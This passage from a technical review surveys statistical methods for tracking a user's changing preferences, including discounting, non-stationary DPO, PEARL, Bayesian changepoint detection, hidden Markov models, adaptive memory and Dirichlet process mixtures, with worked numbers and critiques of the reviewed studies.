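Duran-Martin and colleagues build their framework on this rule, which they credit to Bissiri and colleagues (2016). The rule becomes Bayes' rule when the loss is $-\log P(c \mid \theta)$, and discounting when that loss is multiplied by a weight. *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior* (2023) reports the related result that the power prior is the best compromise, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, between a distribution that ignores the old data and one that pools it at full weight.

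This reply shows that the procedure is coherent, but it doesn't determine which weights to use. A loss that fades by 5% per choice is as legitimate as one that fades by 1%, and the two give intervals of very different widths. The match with the Kalman filter is more useful because it turns the weights into a claim about how fast the user's preferences change, which evidence can support or undermine. The intervals will be about right if preferences change at about the speed that $\lambda$ implies, but if they change faster, the model will be overconfident, even if its updating rule counts as Bayesian.

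### Discounting in robots that ask for comparisons

*Time-Varying Preference Bandits for Robot Behavior Personalization* (2024) applies discounting to a robot that learns how someone wants a task done. The robot shows the user two movements and asks which is better. The method is called discounted preference bandits, after the *bandit* problem, in which a learner repeatedly picks an option and gets feedback only on what it picked. The robot fits a logistic choice model that gives older answers less weight, then chooses its next question by adding the estimated difference in value between two movements to a bonus for uncertainty. Older answers also count less in the uncertainty calculation, so the robot returns to questions it hasn't asked for a while.

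The paper proves that the method's total regret, the value lost by not always asking the best question, grows at most in proportion to $B\sqrt{dT}$, where $T$ is the number of rounds, $d$ the number of features and $B$ the number of times the preference changes. The average loss per round is guaranteed to shrink only if $B$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt{T}$, which requires changes to become rarer over time, so the guarantee doesn't cover someone whose preferences change once a year indefinitely.

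In simulations, the method tracked both gradual and sudden changes better than five established ways of choosing questions. The paper also reports two small user studies. In the first, nine men compared movements of a real robot arm carrying an object over a laptop, and the experimenters put a wine glass on the table halfway through. Participants said the discounted method's final movement matched their wishes better than a standard method's did. In the second, ten people said the same about a simulated ball-throwing robot.

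Neither study isolates the effect of discounting, because the two methods also chose their questions differently. The wine glass is a doubtful example of a changed preference. The participants probably cared about not breaking glasses all along, and the experimenters changed the situation. A robot with a feature for distance from fragile objects could have modeled their preference as fixed throughout.

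### Training a language model on dated preferences

*Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of responses that people have compared. Ordinary DPO gives a comparison from three years ago the same weight as one from yesterday. The paper's version, non-stationary DPO (NS-DPO), requires a date on every comparison.

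NS-DPO assumes that people's choices follow the dynamic Bradley-Terry model, with a reward $r(x,a,t)$ for response $a$ to prompt $x$ at time $t$ in place of the utility. To learn the reward at the present time $T$, it fits that reward to all the comparisons and gives older ones less weight. It doesn't model how the reward changed over time.

DPO avoids a separate reward model by reading the reward off the language model itself. Let $M(a \mid x)$ be the probability that the model in training gives to a response, and $M_0(a \mid x)$ the probability it gave before training. The implied difference in reward between the preferred response $a$ and the rejected one $a'$ is

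$$h(x,a,a') = \tau\log\frac{M(a\mid x)}{M_0(a\mid x)} - \tau\log\frac{M(a'\mid x)}{M_0(a'\mid x)},$$

where $\tau$ controls how closely training holds the model to its starting point. With $\sigma$ as the logistic function, NS-DPO then minimises the weighted loss

$$-\sum_i \lambda^{\,T-t_i-1}\log\sigma\big(h(x_i,a_i,a_i')\big).$$

With $\lambda = 1$ this is ordinary DPO. Suppose the comparisons are spread evenly over 100 time steps and preferences change at step 81. Only 20% of the comparisons reflect the new preference, so ordinary DPO mostly learns the old one. With $\lambda = 0.95$, the new comparisons carry about 65% of the weight.

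Son and colleagues also prove a guarantee for a simplified class of models. They make no assumption about whether preferences drift or jump, only that the total distance they travel stays below a known limit $B_T$. If $\theta^*_t$ is the list of $d$ best parameters at time $t$, the condition is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\lVert\theta^*_{t+1}-\theta^*_t\rVert \le B_T.$$

The proof sets the discount factor to $1-\sqrt{B_T/(dT)}$, so old comparisons lose weight faster when the total movement $B_T$ is larger. The expected loss in reward is then at most proportional to $d\,B_T^{1/2}n^{-1/4}$, up to logarithmic factors, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. For a fixed amount of movement, halving this bound takes sixteen times as much data. If preferences keep moving at a steady pace, $B_T$ grows in proportion to $n$, and the bound gets worse as data accumulate.

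They then tested the method on three kinds of simulated shift, besides a small artificial problem with known parameters:

- In a set of survey questions on global issues, the preferred answers moved gradually from those of the United States to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil.
- In a general set of prompts, one automated judge labelled the comparisons before a changepoint and another labelled them afterwards.
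- In a set of prompts about harmful requests, the labels moved from rewarding helpfulness to rewarding safety, either suddenly or gradually.

The language model was Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, and the score was how often its implied rewards ranked a new pair of responses correctly. On the survey questions, NS-DPO scored above 60%, while methods that ignored time scored around 55%. The gap was as large as 20 percentage points when a sudden change came late and reversed most of the labels. When preferences didn't change, NS-DPO did as well as ordinary DPO. Writing the time step into each prompt hardly helped, so the model didn't learn the trend from the time steps alone.

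In the artificial problem, accuracy stayed above 80% for discount factors from 0.5 to 0.97. The formula from the proof gives about 0.94. A sliding window was more sensitive to its length. It did best at 33 time steps, exactly the time since preferences had stopped changing, and got worse when it reached further back. But the wide range of workable discount factors partly reflects the amount of data, which was 20 comparisons at every step. A single user who makes a hundred choices a year provides much less data, so the choice of discount factor would matter more.

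Son and colleagues assigned the dates in these experiments themselves, and no person changed their mind in any of them. In the tests on harmful requests, they set the discount factor using the location of the changepoint, which a developer wouldn't know. Their formula gives 0.91 for a change at step 51 and 0.76 for one at step 81. NS-DPO can correct a stale estimate, but it produces a single trained model rather than a posterior, so it doesn't show how uncertain the new estimate is.

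### Forgetting only what has changed

Apart from the variance floor, all the methods so far discount all evidence at the same rate. Suppose the assistant also tracks formality, and a user has chosen the informal version 80% of the time over a thousand choices. With the full record, the assistant's interval for the user's probability of choosing informal is about 0.77 to 0.82. If the user's taste in length changes and the assistant discounts everything by 0.95 to keep up, that interval widens to between 0.58 and 0.92, although the user's taste in formality hasn't changed. Separate tallies with separate discount factors would solve this for two attributes. But a neural network spreads a preference over many learned features, so it has no separate tallies to discount.

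*PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) proposes restoring uncertainty only where the model's predictions have gone wrong. A small network converts a description of the user and a candidate response into a list $g$ of 128 numbers, from which it predicts the user's rating. A matrix $A^{-1}$, which plays the role of a posterior variance, represents the model's uncertainty in every direction $g$ can point. The uncertainty about a response is $\sqrt{g^\top A^{-1} g}$. Each rating reduces the uncertainty along its own $g$, and the standard method never restores it.

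PEARL adds a check after each rating. It keeps a running average of its recent prediction errors for the user. If the latest error exceeds that average, and the average isn't already tiny, it adds

$$\eta\,(\text{error})^2\, g g^\top$$

to $A^{-1}$, where $\eta$ is a small constant. Take a direction in which the model has seen 100 observations of unit length. With $\eta = 0.01$, an error of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 cuts the accumulated evidence there to the equivalent of about 80 observations. Directions at right angles to $g$ stay as they were, and a cap prevents the uncertainty from exceeding its starting value. PEARL then picks the response with the highest sum of predicted rating and an exploration bonus, which is larger for uncertain responses and for users it has recently predicted badly.

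So the extra uncertainty affects which responses PEARL tries, and the network learns the new preference from the ratings that follow. Like the other learning methods in the comparison, the network retrains on a sliding window of the latest 2,000 ratings, so the forgetting in its predictions is still uniform.

Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy tested PEARL on PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people rated responses from 21 language models. They kept the 5,011 interactions that had four candidate responses and clearly different ratings. After training on half of each user's data, they reversed the ratings of a share of the users, so that the best response became the worst. Each method then went through the remaining data ten times. The table gives average ratings on the last pass, on a scale from 0 to 1, with the ratings of half the users reversed.

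| Method | Average rating |
|---|---|
| PEARL | 0.641 |
| Resetting all uncertainty when errors are high | 0.621 |
| PEARL without restored uncertainty | 0.616 |
| Uniform discounting, factor 0.999 | 0.614 |
| Always picking the highest prediction | 0.601 |
| Uniform discounting, factor 0.99 | 0.581 |
| Sliding window, best of three | 0.560 |
| Random choice | 0.542 |

PEARL scored 0.040 higher than a greedy policy, which always picks the highest prediction. It also scored 0.025 higher than the best neural bandit baseline, but that baseline is PEARL with the restoring step switched off. When nobody's preferences changed, PEARL scored 0.681 and the greedy policy scored 0.684, a difference that could be due to chance.

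These gains build up over repeated passes through the same data, but real users don't repeat the same conversations ten times. After a single pass with half the users flipped, PEARL led simple picking by 0.4 points, which was not statistically significant, and with a quarter flipped it scored lower. When preferences moved gradually over three passes and then settled, restoring uncertainty added only 0.2 points.

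The trigger may also be less selective than it sounds, since it fired on about 40% of interactions. A version that restored uncertainty after every rating scored 0.637, almost as well as PEARL, so most of the benefit seems to come from restoring uncertainty along the direction of recent ratings rather than from waiting for a surprise.

The artificial flips don't test the case that motivates the method, in which a user changes one preference, such as length, but keeps another, such as formality. The flips reversed every rating by an affected user and left other users' ratings alone. The results support forgetting more about some users than about others, but it is still unknown whether PEARL can protect the unchanged part of one person's preferences.

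In theory, if preferences change in $s$ of $d$ directions, uniform discounting has to add about $d/s$ times as much total uncertainty as a method that targets only those $s$. With 5 of 128 directions, the ratio is about 25. This assumes that the model's uncertainty is about equal in all directions and that the targeted method is given the directions that changed. PEARL has to infer them from individual errors, and one bad rating may be noise.

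PEARL's regret bound depends on four further assumptions. Ratings must have well-behaved noise, prediction errors must settle down while a user's preferences are stable, and the total change in preferences must be limited. The fourth is that the model's stated uncertainty covers its actual error, up to a constant, for every user and response. This is the hardest to accept, because right after a sudden change in preferences, the error is large but the stated uncertainty is still low. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy argue that the cap on restored uncertainty preserves the assumption, but a cap only stops the uncertainty from getting too large, and the danger after a change is that it is too small.

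## Sudden changes and returning preferences

If a user's preference changes suddenly, only the choices made since the change reflect the current preference. Discounting reduces the weight of every past choice a little at each step, including those made since the change. A changepoint detector instead estimates when the change happened and bases its forecast mainly on the choices made since then.

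### The time since the last change

*Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) presented the method that most later Bayesian detectors build on. The method assumes that a preference stays constant for a while and then jumps to a new value drawn from the prior, as in Yu and Cohen's dynamic model. It is "online" because it updates after every observation instead of waiting for the full record.

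The method tracks the *run length* $r$, the number of choices since the last change. At each step, the run length either falls to zero, with a probability called the *hazard* $H$, or grows by one. A constant hazard of 0.01 means one change per 100 choices on average. The hazard can also vary with the run length. For a preference that lasts one school term, the hazard would be close to zero in the first weeks and high around the twelfth. *BLAST* (2025), a recent detector for image data, recommends using knowledge about when changes are likely where it exists, and a constant hazard otherwise.

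After each choice $c_t$, the algorithm goes through five steps:

1. For every possible run length $r$, find the predictive probability $P(c_t \mid r)$, using only the choices in that run.
2. Let each run grow: $P(r+1, c_{1:t}) = P(r, c_{1:t-1})\,P(c_t \mid r)\,(1-H)$.
3. Collect the probability of a reset: $P(0, c_{1:t}) = \sum_r P(r, c_{1:t-1})\,P(c_t \mid r)\,H$.
4. Divide everything by the total, which gives the probability of each run length.
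5. Add the choice to every surviving run's tallies, and start the new run from the original prior.

The forecast for the next choice averages over the run lengths:

$$P(c_{t+1} \mid c_{1:t}) = \sum_r P(c_{t+1} \mid r)\,P(r \mid c_{1:t}).$$

With a constant hazard of 1%, the probability that the run length is exactly zero is always 1%, whatever the user chooses, because step 3 moves 1% of the probability of every run to run length zero. A change in preferences shows up a few choices later, as higher probability on short runs.

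Each choice adds one entry to the list of possible run lengths. Adams and MacKay suggest dropping the least likely run lengths once their combined probability is below a threshold such as 0.0001. They ran the method on well-drilling measurements, share prices and the dates of coal-mining disasters, but not on preferences. In the well data, the forecast became less certain right after each jump, because few relevant measurements were available.

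### Three, four and five long answers

A simplified example shows how quickly evidence of a change builds up. Suppose a user has taken the short answer 80% of the time and now takes several long ones in a row. The assistant considers only one possible changepoint, just before the first of these long answers, and gives it a prior probability of 1%.

If nothing changed, $k$ long answers in a row have a probability of $0.2^k$. If the preference did change, the new rate could be anything between 0 and 1 with equal probability, and averaging over those rates gives $1/(k+1)$. By Bayes' rule,

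$$P(\text{change} \mid k \text{ long}) = \frac{0.01/(k+1)}{0.01/(k+1) + 0.99 \times 0.2^k}.$$

After three long answers, the two terms are 0.0025 and 0.0079, so the probability of a change is about 24%. It rises to 56% after four and 84% after five.

The full algorithm also includes changes that came later in the run of long answers, which raises the probability of a change, and it updates the old run's estimate with the new choices, which lowers it. The two effects nearly cancel. Starting from Beta(81,21) with a hazard of 0.01, the probability that the preference changed during the run is 26% after three long answers, 56% after four and 81% after five.

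The detector's forecast changes just as fast. After five long answers, it puts the probability that the next answer will be short at 0.27, while the probability is still 0.76 under the fixed-preference model and 0.61 with discounting by 0.95.

### False alarms against delay

The results depend heavily on the assumed 1% chance of a change. Suppose the assistant treats the start of every run of long answers as a possible change point and declares a change once the probability of one passes one half. The table shows the results for three assumed chances of a change. A false alarm means that the assistant declares a change when the user still takes the short answer 80% of the time. The last column is for a user who has switched to taking the short answer 20% of the time.

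| Assumed chance | After 3 long | After 4 long | After 5 long | Run needed | Average wait for a false alarm | Average wait to detect a switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3% | 11% | 34% | 6 | 19,530 choices | 14 choices |
| 1% | 24% | 56% | 84% | 4 | 780 choices | 7 choices |
| 10% | 78% | 93% | 98% | 3 | 155 choices | 5 choices |

Raising the hazard from 0.1% to 1% halves the delay and makes false alarms 25 times as frequent, though they are still eight years apart for a user who makes a hundred choices a year. Raising it to 10% shortens the delay by only two more choices, and false alarms then come about every eighteen months. The full algorithm doesn't need an unbroken run, so it reacts sooner to a real switch but is more prone to false alarms. *Bayesian Online Change Point Detection for Baseline Shifts* (2022) also treats the hazard as the setting that adjusts the detector's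 sensitivity.

A designer who doesn't know the hazard can let the model learn it. Duran-Martin and colleagues describe a variant that estimates how often changes occur by tracking the number of changes so far along with the run length. As with the drift rate, one user's record is usually too short for this, so the designer would have to pool data from many users.

Some delay is unavoidable with any setting. *Fuzzy selective state model for forecasting the dynamics of consumer preferences* (2026) simulates shoppers whose liking for a product dips whenever a competitor runs a promotion. The promotion in week 39 makes one of them switch permanently. In that week, the shopper's true preference falls just as it did in earlier promotions, so no method could have told the switch from a passing dip. The difference appears only after the promotion ends, when the shopper doesn't come back.

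A false alarm does less harm if the detector keeps the old run as a possibility. After four long answers, the full algorithm gives the old run a probability of 44%. If the next answer is short, that probability rises to 76%, and the hundred earlier choices count again. A version that saves computation by keeping only the most probable run length would already have discarded those choices.

### When the old preference comes back

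Even the full algorithm wastes information if earlier preferences return. Adams and MacKay assume that the values before and after a change are independent, so every new run starts from the original prior. This is reasonable for a user who moves to a new profession, but if someone alternates between work and leisure, the algorithm has to relearn their preferences after each switch.

A teacher wants long answers during term and short ones in summer. Last term, they took the short answer in 20 of 100 choices. Over the summer they took it 80% of the time, and in September they take five long answers in a row. For the run that began with those five, the detector's posterior for the rate of short answers is Beta(1,6), with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.46. Last term's record alone would give an interval from 0.13 to 0.29. The assistant has that record, but the method can't use it, so every autumn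 the teacher has to make about another hundred choices before the estimate is as precise as it was in June.

### Switching among hidden states

One remedy is to give the model a set of states that a person can move between. In a *hidden Markov model*, the person is always in one of these states, but we see only their choices, not the state. *Detecting Changes in User Preferences using Hidden Markov Models* (2018), which applies the idea to recommender systems, lists the model's three parts: the starting probability of each state, the probability of each observation in each state, and the probabilities of moving between states. The tutorial *Dynamic Latent Class Structural Equation Modeling* (2025) explains that in the *transition matrix*, which holds this last set of probabilities, the diagonal entries are the chances of staying in a state and the other entries are the chances of switching.

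If $A_{m'm}$ is the chance of moving from state $m'$ to state $m$, the update is

$$b_t(m) \propto P(c_t \mid m)\sum_{m'} b_{t-1}(m')\,A_{m'm}.$$

This is the formula for a list of user types, plus a sum that allows for a move before each choice. If the chance of moving is zero, the two formulas are identical.

Suppose a hidden Markov model gives the teacher two states, "summer" with 80% short answers and "term" with 20%, and a 1% chance of switching before each choice. After a long run of short answers, three long ones raise the probability of the term state to 51%, and a fourth raises it to 81%. The changepoint detector needs one more choice to reach similar confidence in a change, because it allows for every possible new rate. Once the hidden Markov model gives the term state a high probability, it also predicts about 20% short answers immediately, without having to estimate the rate again.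 For the same reason, it is more prone to false switches. Three chance long answers in July would be enough to make the term state briefly more probable than the summer state.

*Modeling and Forecasting the Evolution of Preferences over Time* (2017) applies this kind of model to how people travel. Its states are four "modality styles", each with its own model of how people choose a means of transport. Two further models give each traveller's style in the first survey wave and the chance of changing style between waves. That chance depends on the traveller's social and demographic circumstances and on how well the transport network serves them. A better bus service can therefore make the bus a better option for people whose tastes stay the same, and it can also move people into a style with different tastes. A model that includes only one of these effects would attribute all the extra bus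 trips to it.

In a standard hidden Markov model, the chance of leaving a state doesn't depend on how long the person has been in it. If the chance of switching is 1% at each choice, a summer that has lasted 200 choices is no more likely to end than one that has lasted five. *Detecting User Exits from Online Behavior* (2022), a study of when people leave websites, makes the chance of switching depend on the time already spent in the state. An assistant could do the same for school terms, or use the calendar date directly.

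The states themselves must be learned, and the kind of data matters. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, studies robots that learn what people want by asking them to compare movements. One of his examples is a driver who is usually timid but drives aggressively when in a hurry. His method treats the answers as a mixture from several "modes" and tries to recover each mode's preference, but it doesn't model switches over time. He cites a theoretical result that comparisons between two options can be insufficient to recover these preferences, however many comparisons people make, and asks people to rank several options instead.

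The order of the choices can also help, because choices made in the same mode cluster together, as the long answers do for the user who studies one day in five. Unlike a mixture that ignores order, a hidden Markov model can use this clustering.

A list of preference states helps only if the person returns to one of them. If the person's preferences jump to a pattern that none of the states describes, handling that change is part of the separate problem of new preference types.

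### Choosing which memories to use

Nassar and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no list of states. Their method, Bayes with Adaptive Memory (BAM), stores all past data and decides at each step which of them to use. If $D_t$ is the newest batch of data and $D_1, \dots, D_{t-1}$ are the stored ones, the posterior is

$$p(\theta_t \mid D_{1:t}, W) \propto p(\theta_t)\,P(D_t \mid \theta_t)\prod_{j=1}^{t-1}P(D_j \mid \theta_t)^{w_j},$$

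where each weight $w_j$ in the list $W$ is 1 if the method uses that batch and 0 if it leaves it out. Setting every weight to 1 gives ordinary updating, and letting the weights shrink with age gives discounting. In BAM the weights depend on content instead. The method picks the $W$ that maximises

$$\log P(D_t \mid W) - \kappa\sqrt{2\,D(p_W \,\|\, p)}.$$

The first term rewards stored batches that would have predicted the newest one well. In the second, $p_W$ is the distribution over $\theta$ from the chosen batches alone, $p$ is the original prior, and $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between them. This penalty, with strength $\kappa$, makes the method less likely to build a very specific prior from little evidence. There are $2^{t-1}$ possible selections from $t-1$ stored batches, so Nassar and colleagues use a greedy search that doesn't check them all.

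Suppose the teacher's first 15 choices in September include three short answers. A flat prior gives that result a probability of 0.06. Adding a batch from last term, also with three short answers in 15, raises the probability to 0.18. Adding a summer batch with 12 short answers instead lowers it to 0.0007. BAM would therefore use last term's batch and leave out the summer batch.

Nassar and colleagues also ran BAM, discounting and changepoint detection in the simulation where ordinary updating settled on the average of a smoothly moving rate. They used a discount factor of 0.8 per step and a detector hazard of 1/100, and ran 20 repetitions. The changepoint detector followed the rate fairly well but with a slight delay, and its uncertainty jumped at every change it detected. BAM followed the rate without the delay. Its uncertainty rose less when the rate returned to a value it had visited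 before, because BAM could use the earlier data. Without the penalty, BAM's estimates were jumpier than the detector's. With $\kappa = 0.1$ they were smoother, but BAM's uncertainty was higher than that of the other methods.

The paper shows these results as curves, without error scores, and does not include results for discounting. With a factor of 0.8, the average observation in the discounted estimate is about four steps old, so the estimate probably lagged by about four steps. The test also suits BAM well because the rate keeps returning to the same values, which is what BAM is designed for. The rate also changes smoothly, which violates the detector's assumption that it stays constant between jumps.

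Each step of the simulation also supplied 15 outcomes at once. An assistant usually gets one choice at a time, which can make BAM's forecasts swing widely. Suppose BAM has stored 80 short and 20 long answers one by one, and the user now picks a long one. BAM best predicts this choice by selecting the 20 long answers and none of the short ones, so it forecasts a 4% chance that the next choice will be short. If the next choice is short, the best selection becomes all the short answers, and the forecast rises to 99%. A penalty of 0.1 is too weak to prevent this. Grouping choices into batches of 15 would prevent it, but someone who makes a hundred choices a year would take about two months to fill each batch. Larger batches also have a milder form of the problem. BAM picks old data because they agree with the new data and then counts them as independent support, so its intervals may be too narrow.

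A second experiment more closely resembles a preference that changes suddenly and later returns. A simulated cart had to swing up a pole and keep it upright while gravity changed from time to time, sometimes back to an earlier strength. The changepoint detector had to relearn the physics after each change, and its performance dropped sharply. BAM also started from scratch at a new strength but recovered quickly at a familiar one. Nassar and colleagues combined the two methods, using the detector to trigger memory searches. The combination did about as well as BAM alone, with around five searches instead of 60. This looks like the most practical design for a preference model, because the memory search can be delayed until several choices point to a change.

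### Comparing the methods on equal terms

BONE, a general framework by Duran-Martin and colleagues, makes it easier to see where these methods differ by separating three modelling choices. The first is how a preference produces choices, and every method in this section could use the same rule for that. The second is an *auxiliary variable*, which is whatever the model tracks about change besides the preference itself. The third is the prior for the next observation, given that variable.

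| Method | What it tracks about change | Prior for the next choice |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-preference model | Nothing | The current posterior |
| Random walk | Nothing | The current posterior, widened |
| Changepoint detection | Time since the last change | The current run's posterior, or the original prior after a change |
| Hidden states | Which state the person is in | What the model knows about that state |
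| BAM | Which past data fit the present | The posterior from those data |

Duran-Martin and colleagues recommend tracking the run length when stretches don't repeat and selecting past data when they do. Selecting past data takes more computation because the number of possible selections doubles with every observation, while the number of possible run lengths grows by one and the number of hidden states stays fixed.

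BONE also has two computational choices: how to calculate the posterior and how to weight the possible values of the auxiliary variable. Duran-Martin and colleagues held the model of the observations and the posterior calculation fixed so they could compare ways of handling change on the same tasks. They tested a random walk, a changepoint detector that keeps only the most probable run length, a method that pulls the estimate back towards the prior when a change seems likely, and a hybrid of their own. The hybrid also pulls the estimate back in proportion to the probability of a change, but resets completely when that probability is high enough.

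In a simulated classification task whose parameters drifted in a regular cycle, the hybrid made the fewest errors. The detector improved when it could keep more run lengths, but it still made more errors than the hybrid. In a second task, where the parameters drifted slowly and had a 1% chance of jumping at each step, the one-run detector did worst and the other three methods were about equal. But with more than three run lengths and a well-chosen hazard, the detector beat the hybrid. Part of the detector's poor performance therefore came from keeping only one run, which makes every false alarm permanent.

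The methods also forecast hourly electricity demand through the start of the Covid lockdown in March 2020. Before lockdown, the one-run detector reset about twice a day in response to the ordinary daily cycle. After lockdown began, it stopped resetting and adapted slowly, probably because the change wasn't abrupt enough to trigger a reset. The random walk and the hybrid adapted fastest, and the hybrid had the lowest error over the whole record.

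On simulated curves made of separate segments, the hybrid predicted best, even though it detected far fewer changes than there were and another method counted them more accurately. An assistant that only has to forecast the user's next choice can therefore do without an exact history of the user's changes, but a researcher studying when people change their minds needs one. In a regression task with occasional extreme values, the standard detector kept mistaking them for changes and resetting. A version that gave extreme values less weight reset less often and had the lowest error. For an assistant, the extreme values might be choices made on an afternoon when somebody else uses the account.

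None of these tasks involved human preferences, and none of the tested methods could reuse old data. The cyclical task went through ten full cycles, so a method with a memory would have had plenty of earlier data to reuse. Duran-Martin and colleagues classify BAM but do not test it. BAM may therefore do better than a random walk or the hybrid when preferences return, but this has not been measured.

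## New preference types among users

The output of a model with a fixed list of types shows which type fits a user best, but not whether the user matches any of them.

### Why a fixed list always finds a match

Suppose an assistant has 99 users, 60 of type A and 39 of type B. A new user answers six different yes/no questions about how they like answers written. Each answer they give has a probability of 0.1 under type A and 0.2 under type B. If these are the only two types, the probability of type B is

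$$\frac{39 \times 0.2^6}{60 \times 0.1^6 + 39 \times 0.2^6} \approx 0.98.$$

But type B users give the opposite answer to each of these questions 80% of the time. The model reaches 98% only because type A fits even worse.

Now let the model allow a 1% chance that the user belongs to a type it hasn't met. It knows nothing about that type's preferences, so it gives each answer a probability of 0.5. The probability of a new type is then

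$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.5^6}{0.60 \times 0.1^6 + 0.39 \times 0.2^6 + 0.01 \times 0.5^6} \approx 0.86,$$

and type B falls to 14%. The six answers have a probability of 1 in 64 under the new type and about 1 in 39,000 under the two-type model. That ratio of about 600 outweighs prior odds of 99 to 1. The evidence builds up quickly, from 25% after three answers to 48% after four and 70% after five.

Fixed lists are still common, sometimes for good reasons. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) sorts users into $K$ groups from their "good" and "bad" labels on a simulated robot's movements, then trains one control policy per group. The deployer chooses $K$ in advance because every policy needs checking before release. For powered exoskeletons in the United States, this includes software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation. The method divides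 all the probability for each user among the $K$ groups, so a user whose tastes are unlike any group's is still assigned to one. That group's reward model then trains on the user's labels at full weight, which pulls it away from what the other members want.

### The Chinese restaurant process

A designer could simply pick the 1%, but the chance of meeting a new type should fall as the assistant meets more users. The *Chinese restaurant process* gives a rule for this. Customers enter a restaurant with infinitely many tables, each with unlimited seats. The customers are users and the tables are types. If $n$ users have arrived and $n_k$ of them belong to type $k$, the next user's type has the probabilities

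$$P(\text{type } k) = \frac{n_k}{n+\alpha}, \qquad P(\text{new type}) = \frac{\alpha}{n+\alpha}.$$

The *concentration parameter* $\alpha$ controls how readily new types appear. With $\alpha = 1$ and 99 users, the formula gives 60%, 39% and 1%, the prior in the example above. After 9,999 users, the chance of a new type would be 0.01%.

The chance that a new user has a new preference type never reaches zero, so the expected number of types keeps growing, though slowly. With $\alpha = 1$, the expected number is about 5 among 100 users and 10 among 10,000. Among 100 users, it is 1.5 if $\alpha$ is 0.1 and 24 if $\alpha$ is 10.

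The restaurant is one way to describe the *Dirichlet process*, a prior over the entire make-up of a population. Its parameters are $\alpha$ and a *base distribution* $G_0$, the distribution of a type's preferences before anyone has observed that type. The other common description is stick-breaking. The first type makes up a random fraction of the population, the second makes up a random fraction of what remains, and so on forever, with each type's preferences drawn from $G_0$. With $\alpha = 1$, each fraction is one half on average. Averaging over all possible shares gives the restaurant formula.

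The probability of a grouping depends only on the group sizes, so the order in which users arrive doesn't matter. A fixed-preference model makes the same assumption about the order of choices, which causes problems.

### Learning what a new type wants

Once a type exists, the model updates its estimate of the type's preferences by Bayes' rule, with $G_0$ as the prior. In the example, $G_0$ is a flat Beta(1,1) for each of the six questions. If the new user is the first member of a type, the predicted probability that the next member will agree with them is 0.67 on each question. Once the type has five members who all agree, the probability is 0.86.

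If we treat the preferences of types A and B as known, a second user with the same six answers would raise the probability that the first user belongs to a new type from 86% to 97%. The probability that both users belong to the same new type would be 81%, and most of the remaining probability would be that they belong to two different new types.

Statisticians don't know which type each user belongs to, so they use a sampling algorithm. It removes one user from their type and reassigns them at random, where the probability of each type is proportional to the restaurant formula times the likelihood of that user's choices under that type. After doing this for every user, it re-estimates each type's preferences from its current members, then repeats the cycle thousands of times. A new type can later disappear if all its members are reassigned.

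### Reward functions and rankings

Researchers have applied this prior to preferences in several forms. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers what someone wants by looking for a reward function that would make their actions sensible. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (Choi and Kim, 2012) puts a Dirichlet process prior on the reward functions behind a set of recorded behaviours. The method assumes that each recording comes from one fixed reward function, but the number of functions and who produced each recording can be unknown.

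In a simulated highway task, three drivers differed in speed, in favourite lane and in whether they avoided other cars or tried to hit them. From nine short drives, the method found between 3.1 and 3.3 types on average over ten datasets. Choi and Kim then measured how much value a policy based on the estimated reward function would lose under the driver's true one. The loss was about 0.35, compared with 0.52 when every drive was analysed separately. Another clustering method had a loss of 0.89 when it could use up to six types and 4.53 when it could use up to three, the correct number, because it often got stuck in a poor solution. This was a fitting problem, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of leaving the number of types open.

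The method also allows a new recording to come from an unfamiliar reward function. In the highway test, every new drive came from one of the three known drivers, so the test didn't show whether the method could detect an unfamiliar driver.

Given three recordings from each of four people playing a *Mario* video game, the method found five types. It grouped one of the coin collector's games with the expert's and split the enemy killer's games between two types. The reward functions learned for those two types both favoured killing enemies and avoiding coins. A simulated player collected about the same number of coins per level with either function, 7.6 and 7.9, but killed 2.8 enemies with one and 1.9 with the other.

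Zuccato, Vinciotti and Vitelli (2026), in *Bayesian nonparametric Mallows model for clustering preference data*, apply the Dirichlet process to rankings. In the Mallows model, a group has a consensus ranking $\rho$, and a member's ranking $R$ of $n$ items becomes less likely the further it lies from the consensus:

$$P(R \mid \rho, a) = \frac{1}{Z_n(a)}\exp\left(-\frac{a}{n}\,d(R,\rho)\right).$$

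Here $d$ is a distance between rankings, $a$ measures how closely the group's members agree, and $Z_n(a)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. For a new group, averaging over every possible consensus gives each ranking the same probability, $1/n!$, just as each answer had probability 0.5 under the unknown type above. When the sampling algorithm creates a group, it draws the group's first consensus from rankings near the founding user's.

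Zuccato and colleagues simulated 60 datasets, each with 100 users in three groups and 30 items. Each user revealed about eight favourites in half of the datasets and about 30 comparisons between pairs of items in the other half. The method found the right number of groups in 93% and 87% of these datasets, respectively. The usual alternative, which fits models with two to six groups and looks for a bend in a plot of how well they fit, found it in 57% and 33%. This is a weak comparison, because the plot was inconclusive about a quarter of the time. The method's results also depended on its setting $\alpha$. With $\alpha$ at 0.025, the expected number of groups among 100 users under the prior is only 1.13, and Zuccato and colleagues warn that a large value often leads to too many groups.

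For real data, they used 206 people's ratings of 50 films. The posterior probability that there were two groups was about 98%, and the groups' average ages were 32 and 26. To test the forecasts, they hid one comparison per person. On average, the model gave the correct order a probability of 0.68, the same as a model with the number of groups fixed at two in advance. They didn't report the forecasts of a model with a single group, so it isn't clear how much dividing the users helped.

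### Counting too many types

Such a model can find the wrong number of types even with unlimited data. *A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency* (Miller and Harrison, 2013) describes a case in which every observation comes from the same normal distribution, so there is only one type. With $\alpha = 1$, the posterior probability that there is only one type goes to 0 as data accumulate.

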